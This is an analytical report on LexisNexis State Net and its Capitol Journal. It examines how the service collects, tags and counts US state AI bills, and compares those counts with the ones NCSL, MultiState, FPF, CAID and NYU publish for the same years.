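# LexisNexis State Net and its counts of US state AI bills

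## What State Net and the Capitol Journal are

LexisNexis State Net is a commercial online service that tracks bills and regulations in the 50 US states and in Congress. LexisNexis, a legal information company owned by RELX, sells it to people who follow legislatures for work, mostly lobbyists, lawyers and compliance staff. The company also publishes a free news publication, the State Net Capitol Journal, whose writers have also used the database since 2023 to report how many states and how many bills deal with artificial intelligence.

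### Owners, customers and coverage

Legislative specialists started State Net in Sacramento, California, around 1969. Early subscribers connected through dial-up modems with acoustic couplers, a writer at the legal research blog Dewey B Strategic recalled. LexisNexis resold State Net's content under license for about twenty years and extended the arrangement to legislative histories, the committee reports and governors' messages that lawyers read to work out what lawmakers intended (LexisNexis, 2007). State Net remained independent until December 2010, when LexisNexis bought it for an undisclosed sum (LexisNexis, 2010).

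In 2013, LexisNexis added a new web interface to State Net and a tool that forecasts which bills will advance. It made bigger changes in 2019, State Net's fiftieth year, under Daniel Lewis, whose legal analytics company, Ravel Law, had joined LexisNexis two years earlier. Lewis's team moved State Net from LexisNexis's own servers in Dayton, Ohio, to Amazon's cloud, replaced the search engine and added a "Momentum" gauge that shows whether a bill is moving faster or slower than usual. Lewis told Bob Ambrogi, a journalist at LawSites and a registered lobbyist, that the forecasts were more than 80 percent accurate.

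That number is hard to judge alone because most bills fail. MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients and publishes its own AI counts, reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* that fewer than 15 percent of introduced bills become law. Someone who predicted failure every time would therefore be right more than 85 percent of the time, although the two accuracy rates are only loosely comparable because State Net forecasts one stage at a time.

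State Net covers all 50 states, Congress, key territories and ordinances from more than 1,000 municipalities, according to LexisNexis' current product page, *Legislative and Regulatory Tracking Software Solution*. In 2019 it covered 258 cities and counties. LexisNexis does not publish a price and quotes each customer according to the size of the organization and the content it wants. *State Net Four Package Plans* (2019) lists packages ranging from "Essentials", for government affairs and compliance staff, to "Elite", which had the most seats and the most human screening. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a nonpartisan body that serves legislators and their staff, runs its own bill information service on State Net, according to an NCSL user guide (2023).

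### From bill text to alert

In *State Net Government Affairs*, a 2021 product sheet, LexisNexis claims to collect every bill, resolution, executive order and ballot measure in each jurisdiction, along with fiscal statements, committee analyses and floor votes. LexisNexis' *Experience the Modern State Net Service* reports 350 legislative sources and more than 12,000 regulatory agencies. State Net provides proposed amendments, about 20,000 a year, for only 28 states, according to LexisNexis' *Legislative Content Map*. Adopted amendments appear in the next version of a bill's text, and State Net carries every version.

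The company then rewrites titles and summaries in a standard form so that customers can compare bills from different states. According to the 2021 sheet, this took an average of 55 minutes. On its current product page, the company promises only that most information goes online within 24 hours of collection. In the State Net bill tracking reports on Lexis, its legal research service, LexisNexis warns that the synopsis does not change when the bill does, so users should read the full text. A bill that gains or loses an AI section in committee can therefore keep a synopsis of its original text.

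The third step matters most for anyone counting bills. State Net gives every bill and regulation in its database topic assignments, which are subject labels that help users find it. *How do I conduct a search by Topic*, from LexisNexis, describes an index with three levels: major topics, sub-topics and keywords. Its example is a bill about art galleries that serve wine, which might be labeled "Wine", "Artworks and Artists" and "Alcoholic Beverage Licenses". The company says it has over 1,200 topics, and artificial intelligence is one of them. According to LexisNexis' *Search Tools and Filters*, a topic search returns a bill whatever words its drafters chose. This helps when searching for AI bills, because a bill about "automated decision systems" may never contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

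It also means the user relies on whoever or whatever attached the label. LexisNexis does not say in its public descriptions whether analysts or software assign the topics, what definition of AI they use, or whether anyone rechecks a bill's topics after it is amended.

The company discloses much more about issue screening, a service it performs for individual customers. According to a January 2021 LexisNexis product sheet, staff agree with the client on a "roadmap" of what to include and exclude, run layers of searches over topics, summaries and full text, and then have a research analyst review each match by hand. Software finds companion bills and adds them to the client's file. *How LexisNexis State Net Uses Gen AI To Tame Gov't Data*, a sponsored article in Above the Law, describes a keyword search for information privacy that returned about 20,000 measures, which screening reduced to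 just under 8,000. Some of the roughly 12,000 removed measures may have concerned privacy without mattering to a particular client, so the drop does not measure keyword search's error rate. Still, counts from a raw search and a screened list could differ by more than a factor of two.

LexisNexis' October 2019 catalogue, *State Net Issue Channels*, already listed an "Artificial Intelligence" channel. It was in the smallest of four size bands, 0 to 75 bills a year, along with dairy farming and radar. Autonomous vehicles had a separate, larger channel under transportation.

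After sorting bills, LexisNexis tracks their progress. Legislatures use different words for the same event, so LexisNexis converts them into uniform status labels. The tracking reports on Lexis include only actions that advance or change a bill, so they omit deferrals and calendar placements. LexisNexis says it automatically notifies customers when a bill they follow moves or gets a hearing date.

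The newest addition is a second kind of summary, written by generative AI. LexisNexis announced it in April 2026 in *Managing High-Volume Legislation and Regulations with AI-Powered Summaries* (2026). The summary is a short text at the top of the record that gives a bill's requirements, the people and organizations it affects, and the penalties. The feature covers fewer documents than the announcement suggests. According to LexisNexis's help pages, it applies only to bill texts that State Net loaded after December 16, 2025, and regulations loaded after March 5, 2026, and only to documents between 1,500 and 500,000 characters. It excludes prefiled bills, resolutions and budget bills.

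LexisNexis says in *Innovation With Integrity* that the model works only from the document's official text and may not refer to earlier versions. Yet the help page lists "key changes from prior law or previous versions" among the contents of a summary. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the model identifies the changes from the struck-out and underlined passages in the bill itself. LexisNexis does not name the model, describe any human check of the finished summaries or give an error rate. It also does not connect the summaries with topic assignment, so there is no basis for assuming that AI decides which bills count as AI bills.

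### How much there is to track

The April 2026 article promotes the summaries by estimating that spending ten minutes on each state bill proposed in 2025 would take 22,583 hours, or about 11 people working full time for a year. That implies about 135,500 bills. Other figures go back at least to LexisNexis' *Legal Publishing Services 2014* (2013), and they do not all count the same things.

| Date | Figure per year | What it covers | Source |
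|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 150,000+ and 30,000+ | Bills; regulations | LexisNexis |
| 2019 | 135,000 | State bills | Daniel Lewis, in Dewey B Strategic |
| October 2019 | 150,000 | Bills and regulations together, state and federal | LexisNexis |
| January 2021 | 200,000+ | "Measures" of all kinds | LexisNexis |
| April 2026 | About 135,500 (implied) | State bills proposed in 2025 | LexisNexis |
| April 2026 | 150,000+ | Legislative and regulatory measures together | LexisNexis |
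| Current product page | 150,000+ and 50,000 | Legislative measures; regulatory measures | LexisNexis |

The word "measure" usually means any item a legislature acts on, including bills and resolutions, but LexisNexis also uses it for agency regulations.

Most of the figures can still be reconciled. The 135,500 state bills and the roughly 10,000 federal bills that Lewis mentioned in 2019 add up to about 145,500. Resolutions could bring that above 150,000 legislative measures, and another 50,000 regulations would bring the total to about 200,000. The figure of 150,000 for bills and regulations combined does not fit. LexisNexis does not explain it, but someone may have attached the word "regulatory" to the legislative total. The 135,500 figure is the one to use when calculating AI bills as a share of all state bills.

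The company's figure of 135,500 bills for 2025 is almost the same as the one Lewis gave six years earlier, so its own numbers hardly show the trend toward more and more bills that the April 2026 article also describes. If both figures are roughly right, a rise in AI bills over that period is not a by-product of legislatures filing more bills overall.

### The Capitol Journal

The Capitol Journal covers politics and policy in all 50 states, and each edition has a map or chart that compares them on some issue, according to LexisNexis' help page *State Net Capitol Journal*. In February 2026 the front page of LexisNexis' *Capitol Journal* carried a longer "spotlight" story and weekly columns on health, technology, and insurance and finance. The spotlight story, on geolocation privacy, was by the correspondent Brian Joseph. LexisNexis' list of technology posts shows it under another name, Mary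 Anne Peck, presumably the person who put it online, so the article itself is a better source for the author's name when citing the Journal.

Much of the technology coverage is about AI. Of the 25 posts on that list, which runs from about August 2025 to April 2026, 15 mention AI or chatbots in the headline.

The Journal is free because it brings in customers. LexisNexis' 2024 article *Fight Over AI Bill in CA, Skyrocketing Bitcoin ATM Fraud & More* ends by inviting readers to contact a State Net representative and offering 30 days of free AI alerts, available only to government affairs, legal and compliance professionals. LexisNexis' *State Net Artificial Intelligence Legislative and Regulatory Updates* makes a similar offer next to a map of AI legislation by state. LexisNexis' *2023 Is Just the Tip of the Iceberg* promises a "free AI report", but the small print requires readers to meet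 a sales representative before receiving it.

LexisNexis profits when readers feel there are too many bills to follow unaided, and it has no commercial reason to prefer a narrow definition of an AI bill to a broad one. These incentives don't make its counts wrong. The writers have a large database to draw on, and careless numbers would harm a company that sells accurate information to lobbyists.

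### What a count depends on

Two trackers can honestly report different bill totals for the same legislatures in the same week. Much of the difference comes from ordinary procedure, which varies by state.

Most state legislatures convene in January, so bill counts climb steeply in the first weeks of the year. In 2026, 46 of the 50 met. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke noted in *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) that Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only every other year, and that all but North Dakota had considered many AI and privacy bills in 2025. A comparison of 2026 with 2025 has to allow for the absence of these four states.

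Many states let legislators prefile bills, or submit them before the session opens. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* reported that by November 20, 2026, Texas lawmakers had prefiled over 30 AI-related bills for a session that begins on January 12, 2027. A bill is introduced only when someone formally puts it before a chamber, and the step from prefiling to introduction can distort a count. LexisNexis tells customers that State Net covers prefiled bills in every state but that the states handle them differently. In Arkansas, a bill keeps its number from prefiling through introduction. In New Hampshire, a draft labeled LSR 12 later became H 201, and State Net could link the two. Wyoming doesn't indicate which draft an introduced bill came from, so one proposal can appear in the database as two records. LexisNexis's *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) counted "pre-filed or introduced"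 AI bills together.

Carryover lets an unfinished bill continue into the second year of a two-year session. MultiState counted 44 states that entered a second year in 2026, and 23 of them allow carryover. In those 23, a 2025 bill could still pass in 2026 without being reintroduced, so it belongs in a 2026 count of pending bills but not in a count of new ones. In the other 21, unfinished bills died, and a sponsor who wanted to try again had to file a new bill. A refiled proposal is therefore counted in both the 2025 and 2026 totals.

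Companion bills are matching bills in a legislature's two chambers. New York's law on the safety of frontier AI models, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, had two bill numbers, AB 6453 and SB 6953. A tracker may count these as one bill or two. State Net users can also filter a search by "process date", which is the day a measure entered the database and may differ from the day it was introduced.

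A bill that becomes law is "enacted". Legislatures also pass resolutions, which are "adopted" and may only set up a study or state an opinion. Some trackers publish a combined total of the two, so what looks like a count of new AI laws can include resolutions that don't regulate anyone.

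## How State Net counts and sorts AI bills

LexisNexis publishes its AI bill counts in Capitol Journal stories when they are relevant, rather than as a regular series. The writers describe the counts differently nearly every time, and their wording is often the only indication of what they counted.

### The published counts

The earliest count appeared in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. LexisNexis reported that lawmakers in at least 28 states had introduced "bills or resolutions relating to AI" so far that year. Most of the measures would have created task forces, commissions or agencies. Only Georgia had enacted any, and LexisNexis gave the example of a bill that funded an AI manufacturing project.

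A month later, the company disclosed how it counted. In LexisNexis' *AI Decision Making Poses Unique Challenge for State Legislators, Regulators*, Brian Joseph reported that 144 measures in 33 states contained the phrase "artificial intelligence." According to a box on the same page, 33 states had considered measures "relating to AI," up from 28 the previous month. So "relating to AI" probably meant, at least that spring, that a measure contained the phrase "artificial intelligence." Joseph judged that only about 30 of the 144 dealt substantially with AI governance or ethics. Anyone can repeat a phrase search, but it also catches bills that mention AI only in passing.

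The next two figures were vaguer. In May, Clark's *Generative AI Has State Legislatures Rushing to Take Action* reported that "more than half of the states" had considered or enacted measures related to AI, which was already true in March, when the figure was 28. In September, LexisNexis' *Emergence of AI-Related Legislation Points to New Frontier for Corporate Compliance* (2023) raised the figure to more than two-thirds of the states, or at least 34, but described the bills as ones that "seek to address AI governance or ethics issues".

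That description is hard to believe. In April, only about 30 bills nationwide had fit it. In December, LexisNexis' *Top Issues for State Lawmakers in 2024* (2023) counted "at least 35" states with any AI bill or resolution, 17 of which had enacted one. Both figures could be right only if nearly every state with an AI bill or resolution had one on governance or ethics. More likely, someone attached a narrow label to the broad count.

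State Net's closest figure to a full-session total is for 2024. In LexisNexis' *Top Issues for State Lawmakers in 2025* (2024), Joseph reported that state lawmakers had considered 679 measures "referring to" AI by mid-November, well after most legislatures had finished their sessions. Of these, 265 bills in 36 states "dealt substantively" with the technology, and 22 of those states enacted such bills. This count is also the most informative because it gives a loose figure and a strict one for the same period, with the loose figure about two and a half times the strict one. LexisNexis does not explain how its staff decided which bills were substantive.

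For 2025, the Journal took its overall figures from NCSL, which makes its own selection of bills from State Net's records. LexisNexis' *State Legislatures Continue to Tackle AI Use in Healthcare* (2025) reports that NCSL had counted more than 1,140 AI bills by September, when California's governor still had bills to sign. In December, LexisNexis' *Will Trump’s Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025) cited NCSL's finding that lawmakers in all 50 states had introduced AI bills and 40 states had enacted them.

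The latest overall count is from January 13, 2026, when LexisNexis reported more than 150 bills "concerning AI" in 19 states. The technology headlines it listed through April 2026 include no newer count.

| Date of count | Figure | What it covers | Period | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 28+ states | Bills or resolutions "relating to AI" | 2023 to date | State Net |
| Mid-April 2023 | 144 measures, 33 states | Measures containing "artificial intelligence" | 2023 to date | State Net |
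| May 2023 | More than half of states | Measures "related to AI" | 2023 to date | State Net |
| September 2023 | More than two-thirds of states | Bills on AI "governance or ethics issues" | 2023 to date | State Net |
| December 2023 | 35+ states | Bills or resolutions "relating to AI" | 2023 | NCSL and State Net |
| Mid-November 2024 | 679 measures | Measures "referring to" AI | 2024 to date | State Net |
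| Mid-November 2024 | 265 bills, 36 states | Bills dealing "substantively" with AI | 2024 to date | State Net |
| September 2025 | 1,140+ bills | "AI bills" | 2025 to date | NCSL, using State Net |
| December 2025 | 50 states | Bills "dealing with" AI | 2025 | NCSL, using State Net |
| January 2026 | 150+ bills, 19 states | Bills "concerning AI", prefiled or introduced | First two weeks of 2026, plus prefiling | State Net |

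### Why these figures do not make a trend line

In 2023 LexisNexis mostly counted states with AI bills, and later it led with the number of measures or bills. A count of states rises quickly at first because one bill is enough to add a state. That count reached 50 in 2025 and can't go higher, however many more bills legislators file.

The periods differ even more. The December 2023 figure covers almost a whole year, while the January 2026 figure covers two weeks plus whatever legislators had filed in advance. Comparing 679 measures in 2024 with 150 bills in 2026 would wrongly suggest that the number had collapsed.

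Changes in wording can also hide growth. The 2023 count of 35 states includes any state with a measure relating to AI, while the 2024 count of 36 includes only states with a substantive bill. The 2024 count might well have been higher under the 2023 rule.

One pair of counts can be compared fairly, the 28 states of March 2023 and the 33 of April. LexisNexis compared them itself, and they seem to come from the same search. The 144 measures of April 2023 and the 679 of November 2024 are harder to compare. "Containing the phrase" and "referring to" sound like the same test, but the second count was taken seven months later in the calendar year. Since legislators file most of their bills early in the year, a good part of the increase is probably real, though these two numbers can't show how much.

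The March 2023 LexisNexis article cites NCSL's count of at least 17 states that introduced "general AI bills or resolutions" in 2022, including Colorado, Illinois, Vermont and Washington, which enacted them. It then gives State Net's count of 28 states for 2023. Interest in AI almost certainly grew between the two years, but the difference of 11 states doesn't measure that growth because the two organizations counted differently. "General" suggests that NCSL left out bills about particular uses of AI, whereas the State Net examples in the article include bills on mental health care, advertising and sexual deepfakes. Counting more kinds of bills in 2023 exaggerates the growth. The difference in counting periods understates it, because NCSL's count covered a full year and State Net's covered less than three months.

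### The January 2026 count, worked through

LexisNexis gave separate figures for seven of the 19 states: Missouri had 26 bills, Florida 14, Indiana eight, Washington and New Hampshire seven each, New York six and Ohio five. Missouri had more than a third of these 73 bills and about a sixth of the national total.

The other 12 states, which have no published figures, must therefore have had at least 78 bills between them, an average of six and a half each. At least one of them must have had seven or more, which is more than Ohio or New York had. The seven listed states are therefore not the seven with the most bills, although LexisNexis introduced them as legislatures "taking a particular interest" in AI.

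The count is hard to check further because the article lists 22 bills, about one in seven of the total, from 12 states and does not identify the other seven states. It lists Washington's HB 2225 and SB 5984 as companion bills, but LexisNexis does not explain whether its total counts them once or twice. The list also wrongly credits California's SB 867 to Alex Padilla, a US senator, instead of state senator Steve Padilla.

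The count almost certainly leaves out most bills carried over from 2025. NCSL tracked more than 1,140 AI bills that year, and many carried over, so a count of all pending bills would have been far above 150. The figure is best read as a count of new filings for the 2026 sessions.

A count taken two weeks into January shows that legislators in at least 19 states had AI proposals ready before or just as their sessions opened, and the named bills show what some of those proposals were about. Missouri's 26 bills are good evidence that its legislators file many AI bills early, but weak evidence that the state will regulate AI more than others. One member who files several bills can noticeably change a count of that size, and Representative Scott Miller sponsored two of the six Missouri bills that LexisNexis named.

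Joseph also used the count to gauge the effect of President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, which seeks to curb state regulation of AI. He concluded that lawmakers were "still showing a strong sense of urgency". He may be right, but the count isn't enough to establish this. Some of the 150 bills were prefiled, and LexisNexis did not separate bills submitted before the order from those submitted after it. It also did not give a figure for the same date in 2025.

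IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* cites estimates of at least 240 new bills by February 1, in addition to those held over from 2025. The two counts may have used different rules, but an increase of more than half in under three weeks is to be expected at that time of year.

A state's absence from January's list of 19 was a weak guide to whether it would pass an AI law. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by July 1, so at least ten of them were not on the January list. Brennen's count is separate from State Net's, and some of the laws may have begun as 2025 bills.

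### What makes a bill an AI bill

LexisNexis has published no rule for deciding which measures count as AI bills, even on its page about AI tracking. The Journal's articles say only that the measures contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", relate to AI, refer to it, concern it or deal with it substantively. An outsider could apply only the first of these descriptions as a test.

Even the meaning of "substantively" has changed. In April 2023, the bills Joseph counted as substantial were those on governance and ethics, and specifically on automated decision-making. In 2024, bills only had to deal substantively "with the technology", which would include a bill on deepfakes or AI research funding. The increase from 30 out of 144 bills to 265 out of 679 therefore doesn't show that AI bills had become more serious.

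The January 2026 article has the same problem. One of the Missouri bills it names, HB 1913, would penalize people who disclose "intimate digital depictions". Whether that counts as an AI bill depends on whether the person counting looks for AI in the text or considers how people usually make such images. LexisNexis did not say whether the count of 150 came from a phrase search, from the topic labels or from someone reading the bills.

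Legislators have the same difficulty. LexisNexis' *Disclosure Becomes Legislators’ Latest Tool for Regulating AI* (2024) quotes a 2024 podcast in which California state senator Tom Umberg said that a law requiring companies to disclose their use of AI must first define AI.

### Three ways of sorting

LexisNexis also has no fixed way of sorting AI bills. In the May 2023 paper, Clark used five themes from NCSL: government use and oversight, employment, health services, explicit content, and transparency. The September 2023 article reused these themes with mostly the same examples.

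In early 2024, LexisNexis switched to categories from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work on data protection. The categories were algorithmic discrimination, automated employment decisions, an "AI Bill of Rights", and working groups to study AI. They covered only bills about the private sector, and the Journal reported that a quarter of legislatures had considered such bills by late February. That figure is far below the 35 states of two months earlier because it covers fewer kinds of bill and only the first weeks of a new year.

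By January 2026 the Journal was grouping bills by what people use AI for. LexisNexis listed eight bills on chatbots, four on therapy and two on insurance claims, and put another eight under a heading for other notable bills.

Whether a bill fits a category depends on the scheme. Oklahoma's HB 3577, from 2024, would have required health insurers to disclose whether they use AI to review claims for treatment. The Journal described it as "defying categorization" under the IAPP's scheme. It would have fit two of NCSL's 2023 themes, health services and transparency, and in 2026 it would have fit well near the insurance bills. The IAPP's 2024 categories also had no place for California's SB 1047, a safety bill for developers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed a narrower law in 2025 on the same subject, which became one of the main areas of later AI law.

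The lists under each heading are samples. For example, Joseph's chatbot list omits Ohio and Tennessee. Both were on a Pluribus News list of states with chatbot bills, which Clark (2026) relayed in *Meta's Nuclear Energy Deal and AI Chatbot Bills* on the same day as the January count.

Counts of bills on a single subject can be more useful than overall counts because the subject is easier to define. LexisNexis' *AI in Insurance* found at least six states with bills on AI in insurance in 2023. By July 2025, according to LexisNexis, at least 17 states had bills to limit the use of AI in underwriting and claims. The 2025 description is narrower, so the growth is probably real. Other subject counts are harder to compare. For example, the Journal's July 2024 figure for AI disclosure, at least 40 measures in 15 states, came from NCSL and covered a two-year legislative period.

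The counts by subject also need checking. In the September 2025 health care article, a box says 13 states had enacted laws on AI in health care, but the text says at least 12 bills in ten states and then lists 11. LexisNexis attributes both the box and the text to NCSL's analysis of State Net data and does not explain the difference. A bill can also fall under more than one subject. The Maryland law on that list covers insurers' reviews of medical care, so it would belong in the counts of both health and insurance bills, and adding those counts together would include it twice.

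### How the forecasts turned out

Each December the Journal predicts the top issues for the coming year. The predictions rarely include a number or outcome that could prove them wrong. They are mostly forecasts that legislators will keep paying attention to an issue, which is likely for AI.

For 2025, LexisNexis predicted that AI would remain a leading issue, that a "wave" of health care bills was beginning, and that a bill by Texas representative Giovanni Capriglione could set a standard for Republican states. In a news column from the same season, it quoted software lobbyist Craig Albright, who expected that resistance in Washington to federal regulation would push states to act.

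The general prediction held up well. According to IAPP, NCSL counted 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025. The health prediction held up even better at first. Joseph (2025) reported on February 11 that lawmakers had already nearly matched the previous year's total of health care AI bills. The Colorado General Assembly's *State Legislation on AI and Health Introduced Between 2023 and 2025*, which uses NCSL's data, puts the number at 15 in 2023 and 168 in 2025. Its three-year total of 247 leaves 64 for 2024, so the 2025 number was more than two and a half times the 2024 number. Laws did not keep pace. Joseph counted nine enacted measures for 2024, and the Journal's September 2025 article reported at least 12 so far in 2025.

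Capriglione's bill passed in 2025 in a reduced form. IAPP's *US state AI legislation* notes that Texas will follow Utah in setting up a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test AI products under relaxed rules. It is doubtful that Texas set a standard, because the laws Brennen describes in Republican-led states in 2026 are mostly about chatbots, insurers, pricing and data centers, rather than broad statutes like the Texas law.

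LexisNexis expected "a lot more action on AI" in 2026, provided that Trump's order did not deter legislators. But Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 in 39 states a year earlier. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws. The legislative calendar is another likely cause. Four states have no regular session in 2026, which could explain a drop of up to four states out of the ten. Ten of the states without a new AI law, including California, were also still in session.

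The Journal did better at picking subjects, naming health care, insurance, algorithmic pricing, hiring and data centers. Brennen found at least six new laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, new limits on pricing in Connecticut and Nebraska, and 28 data center laws, one more than at the same point in 2025. Many of the data center laws gave states more control over construction and power costs, while earlier ones had mainly granted tax breaks.

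The forecast about hiring is the weakest of the five. The Journal expected discrimination by hiring software to remain a priority in Democratic states whatever the president did. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado sharply cutting back its 2024 law. That does not rule out narrower laws on hiring alone, but the forecast implied a different trend.

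The December article did not list chatbots, which became the busiest area of the year. Brennen counted more than 100 chatbot bills and 14 laws by July, after only two states had passed such laws in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup lobbying group Engine, gives a similar count of close to 100 bills in 34 states. The Journal did have the information, as its technology list includes a news column from about November 2025 headlined "Coming Wave of AI Chatbot Legislation". The weekly columns are therefore a useful addition to the annual forecast for anyone using the Journal to see what is coming.

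## Choosing between State Net, NCSL and other trackers

Several other organizations count state AI bills, and their totals for 2025 range from 210 to more than 1,200. The totals differ mostly because each organization includes different bills. NCSL is the closest to State Net because it works from State Net's records.

### How State Net and NCSL are connected

NCSL's link with LexisNexis goes back to at least 2015, since a copy of NCSL's *50-State Searchable Bill Databases* (2015) carries the credit "Via LexisNexis". In 2021, NCSL wrote that it had "partnered with State Net LexisNexis" to give legislators and their staff a searchable bill database. In a flyer, NCSL (2023) called this database, the Bill Information Service, "powered by LexisNexis State Net". NCSL (2026) still called State Net a partner when it advertised a training session for September 2026. None of these sources gives the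 terms of the arrangement, such as whether NCSL pays.

The Bill Information Service searches all legislation, and only NCSL members, legislators and legislative staff can use it. NCSL's list of AI bills is a separate database, one of more than 50 public ones on particular issues that NCSL says its own staff "curate and maintain".

Bill links show the same division of labor. The bill links in NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), slides for state arts agencies, lead to State Net and LexisNexis servers, and one address includes the tag "ncsl". Links in Clark's May 2023 paper for LexisNexis also lead to State Net's server. Most of the links in Richmond's *Summary of Enacted AI Legislation or Adopted Resolutions in 2023*, which a law student compiled from NCSL's database, lead there too.

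The links are good evidence that the two organizations share a source of bill texts, but no evidence that they choose the same bills. Richmond notes that NCSL's 2023 database left out autonomous vehicles and facial recognition, and LexisNexis has announced no such exclusion for its counts. But if State Net missed a bill, NCSL could easily miss it too, so agreement between their totals is weak evidence that both are complete.

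NCSL's user guide also partly explains how State Net sorts bills by topic, which LexisNexis does not. According to the guide, State Net crafts the topic searches, and users can hover over an icon to see what "the algorithm powering each topic search" includes. Software therefore does at least part of the sorting, and someone with a login can read the definition. NCSL staff may start from State Net's AI topic when they build their own list, but NCSL doesn't say so.

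### What each tracker includes

NCSL's tracker defines AI legislation broadly. Richmond's list includes resolutions, Georgia's 2023 budget because of a $5 million item for AI in manufacturing, and a New Mexico spending bill because of $290,000 for AI equipment at one charter school. Richmond marked a Texas law on notifying crime victims as "Not really AI related but on the tracker".

MultiState's definition is at least as broad. The firm combines the definitions its many clients use, so it counts bills on autonomous vehicles and facial recognition, study committees, and budget items that promote AI investment or education.

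*The State of State AI* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups, has a narrower scope. It covers bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies that develop or use AI. It excludes bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on areas such as elections, housing and public education. A weekly series carried by LexBlog (2026) has a similar focus and also leaves out deepfakes and insurance. The Capitol Journal, by contrast, treats insurance as one of the main AI subjects.

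The Transparency Coalition (2025) is a Seattle nonprofit whose advocacy arm works with lawmakers to support legislation. The announcement of its 2025 report gives no inclusion rule, but the examples suggest a broader rule than FPF's. They include an Illinois law requiring human instructors at community colleges, and Kansas and Oregon bans on using foreign AI systems such as DeepSeek on state computers.

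The University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) identifies AI bills by keyword, according to its *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*. It takes bill data from Plural Policy, a nonpartisan aggregator, and searches titles and any available full text for about 128 patterns. It calls a bill "core" if AI is the main subject and "adjacent" if AI is a tool or concern in another field, such as health care. For Colorado's 2024 session, CAID reports four core AI laws and twelve more bills that touched on AI-related themes.

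CAID tested its patterns on about 650 hand-classified bills and dropped 36 patterns that were too general, including "data" and "bias". That should have removed many false matches, but a keyword match shows only that a term appears, so some core bills may be about something else.

CAID also compares its results with NCSL's list. CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* reports that the search catches every bill that appears in both sources, but that would be true however many NCSL bills it missed, so it doesn't show that the search is complete. The same article mentions 3,502 "NCSL-confirmed AI laws", while the tracker's methods page gives about 2,600 NCSL bills. The 3,502 can't all be laws, because NCSL's database includes bills that never passed.

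New York University's Center on Technology Policy publishes counts of enacted laws. It counts data center laws separately from AI laws, so anyone quoting its figures has to decide whether to add the two.

| Tracker | Cost | Updates | Categories | Access to the bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Net | By quote; Capitol Journal free | Continuous tracking; AI counts irregular | Over 1,200 topics | Customers |
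| NCSL | AI database free | Monthly | 25 topics | Public database |
| MultiState | Map free; full newsletter by subscription | Newsletter most weeks | Dozens of internal subtopics | State-by-state map |
| FPF | Free | Yearly report | Four main groups, 18 subcategories | Names bills that advanced |
| Transparency Coalition | Report free to download | Yearly report | Themes such as deepfakes and chatbots | Report covers every new law |
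| CAID | Free | "Regularly" | Core and adjacent, plus concepts | Public database |
| NYU center | July 2026 article free | Every December, with a July article in 2026 | AI and data centers | July article names examples |

### The 2025 counts compared

NCSL has no single 2025 figure. The supplement to FPF's report, by Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), gives NCSL's total as 1,033 bills, while the Capitol Journal reported more than 1,140 in September. FPF published its supplement in October, so it probably used an earlier copy of NCSL's list. In March 2026, an NCSL policy associate told an Arizona House committee that it had tracked "over 1,200 bills", according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026). That article is an AI-written summary of the hearing, so the recording is a better source, but the figure fits the upward trend.

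| Tracker | Date of count | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, in Gluck and colleagues | Published October 2025 | 1,033 | Not given | n/a |
| NCSL, staff briefing | March 2026 | Over 1,200 | Not given | n/a |
| MultiState | Full year | 1,208 | 145 (144 in its year-end review) | 12% |
| CAID | Full year, undated | 657 core | Not given | n/a |
| Transparency Coalition | Late October 2025 | Nearly 600 | 73 | About 12% |
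| FPF | Published October 2025 | 210 | 20 enrolled or enacted | 9.5% |
| Brennen, NYU center | Full year | Not given | 159, plus 37 on data centers | n/a |

MultiState and NCSL count nearly the same number of bills, but they include different things. MultiState includes bills on autonomous vehicles and facial recognition, which NCSL left out at least in 2023. NCSL includes resolutions and covers some territories. The similar totals are partly a coincidence and don't mean that the lists contain the same bills.

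MultiState's and FPF's counts differ mostly because they cover different subjects. In MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, 67 of the year's 144 laws restrict deepfakes and only 28 impose requirements on the private sector, which is much closer to FPF's count of 20. The 67 deepfake laws alone nearly equal the Transparency Coalition's total for all subjects.

FPF also sorted NCSL's bills to test the effect of its own focus. Gluck and colleagues found 295 bills that would put obligations on industry and 685 that would not. These add up to 980, and the supplement does not account for the other 53 bills on NCSL's list. About 160 of FPF's own 210 bills would put obligations on industry, so FPF left out many of the 295, presumably because they covered subjects it excludes, such as elections or housing.

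CAID's core count falls in the middle, as expected for a list that covers every subject but requires AI to be central. Its yearly figures are harder to reconcile with its total. CAID counts 64 core bills in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025, and describes 2023 as the record until 2025, so 2024 can have had at most 328. Its total since 2019 is 2,736, which leaves at least 1,359 bills for 2019 to 2021 and 2026 combined. Either 2026 had a very large number of bills or the yearly figures leave some out.

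The trackers also differ on when the growth happened. MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and 635 in 2024, which would put the big jump in 2024. CAID may have counted some 2024 bills under 2023, because it downloads its data in files that each cover a legislative session, and many sessions last two years.

Outdated figures add to the confusion. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, February 2026) said that 38 states had enacted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025. Brennen had counted laws in 39 states by July 1, 2025, and in 46 by the end of the year, so the February article was probably repeating a midyear count.

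### Enactment rates

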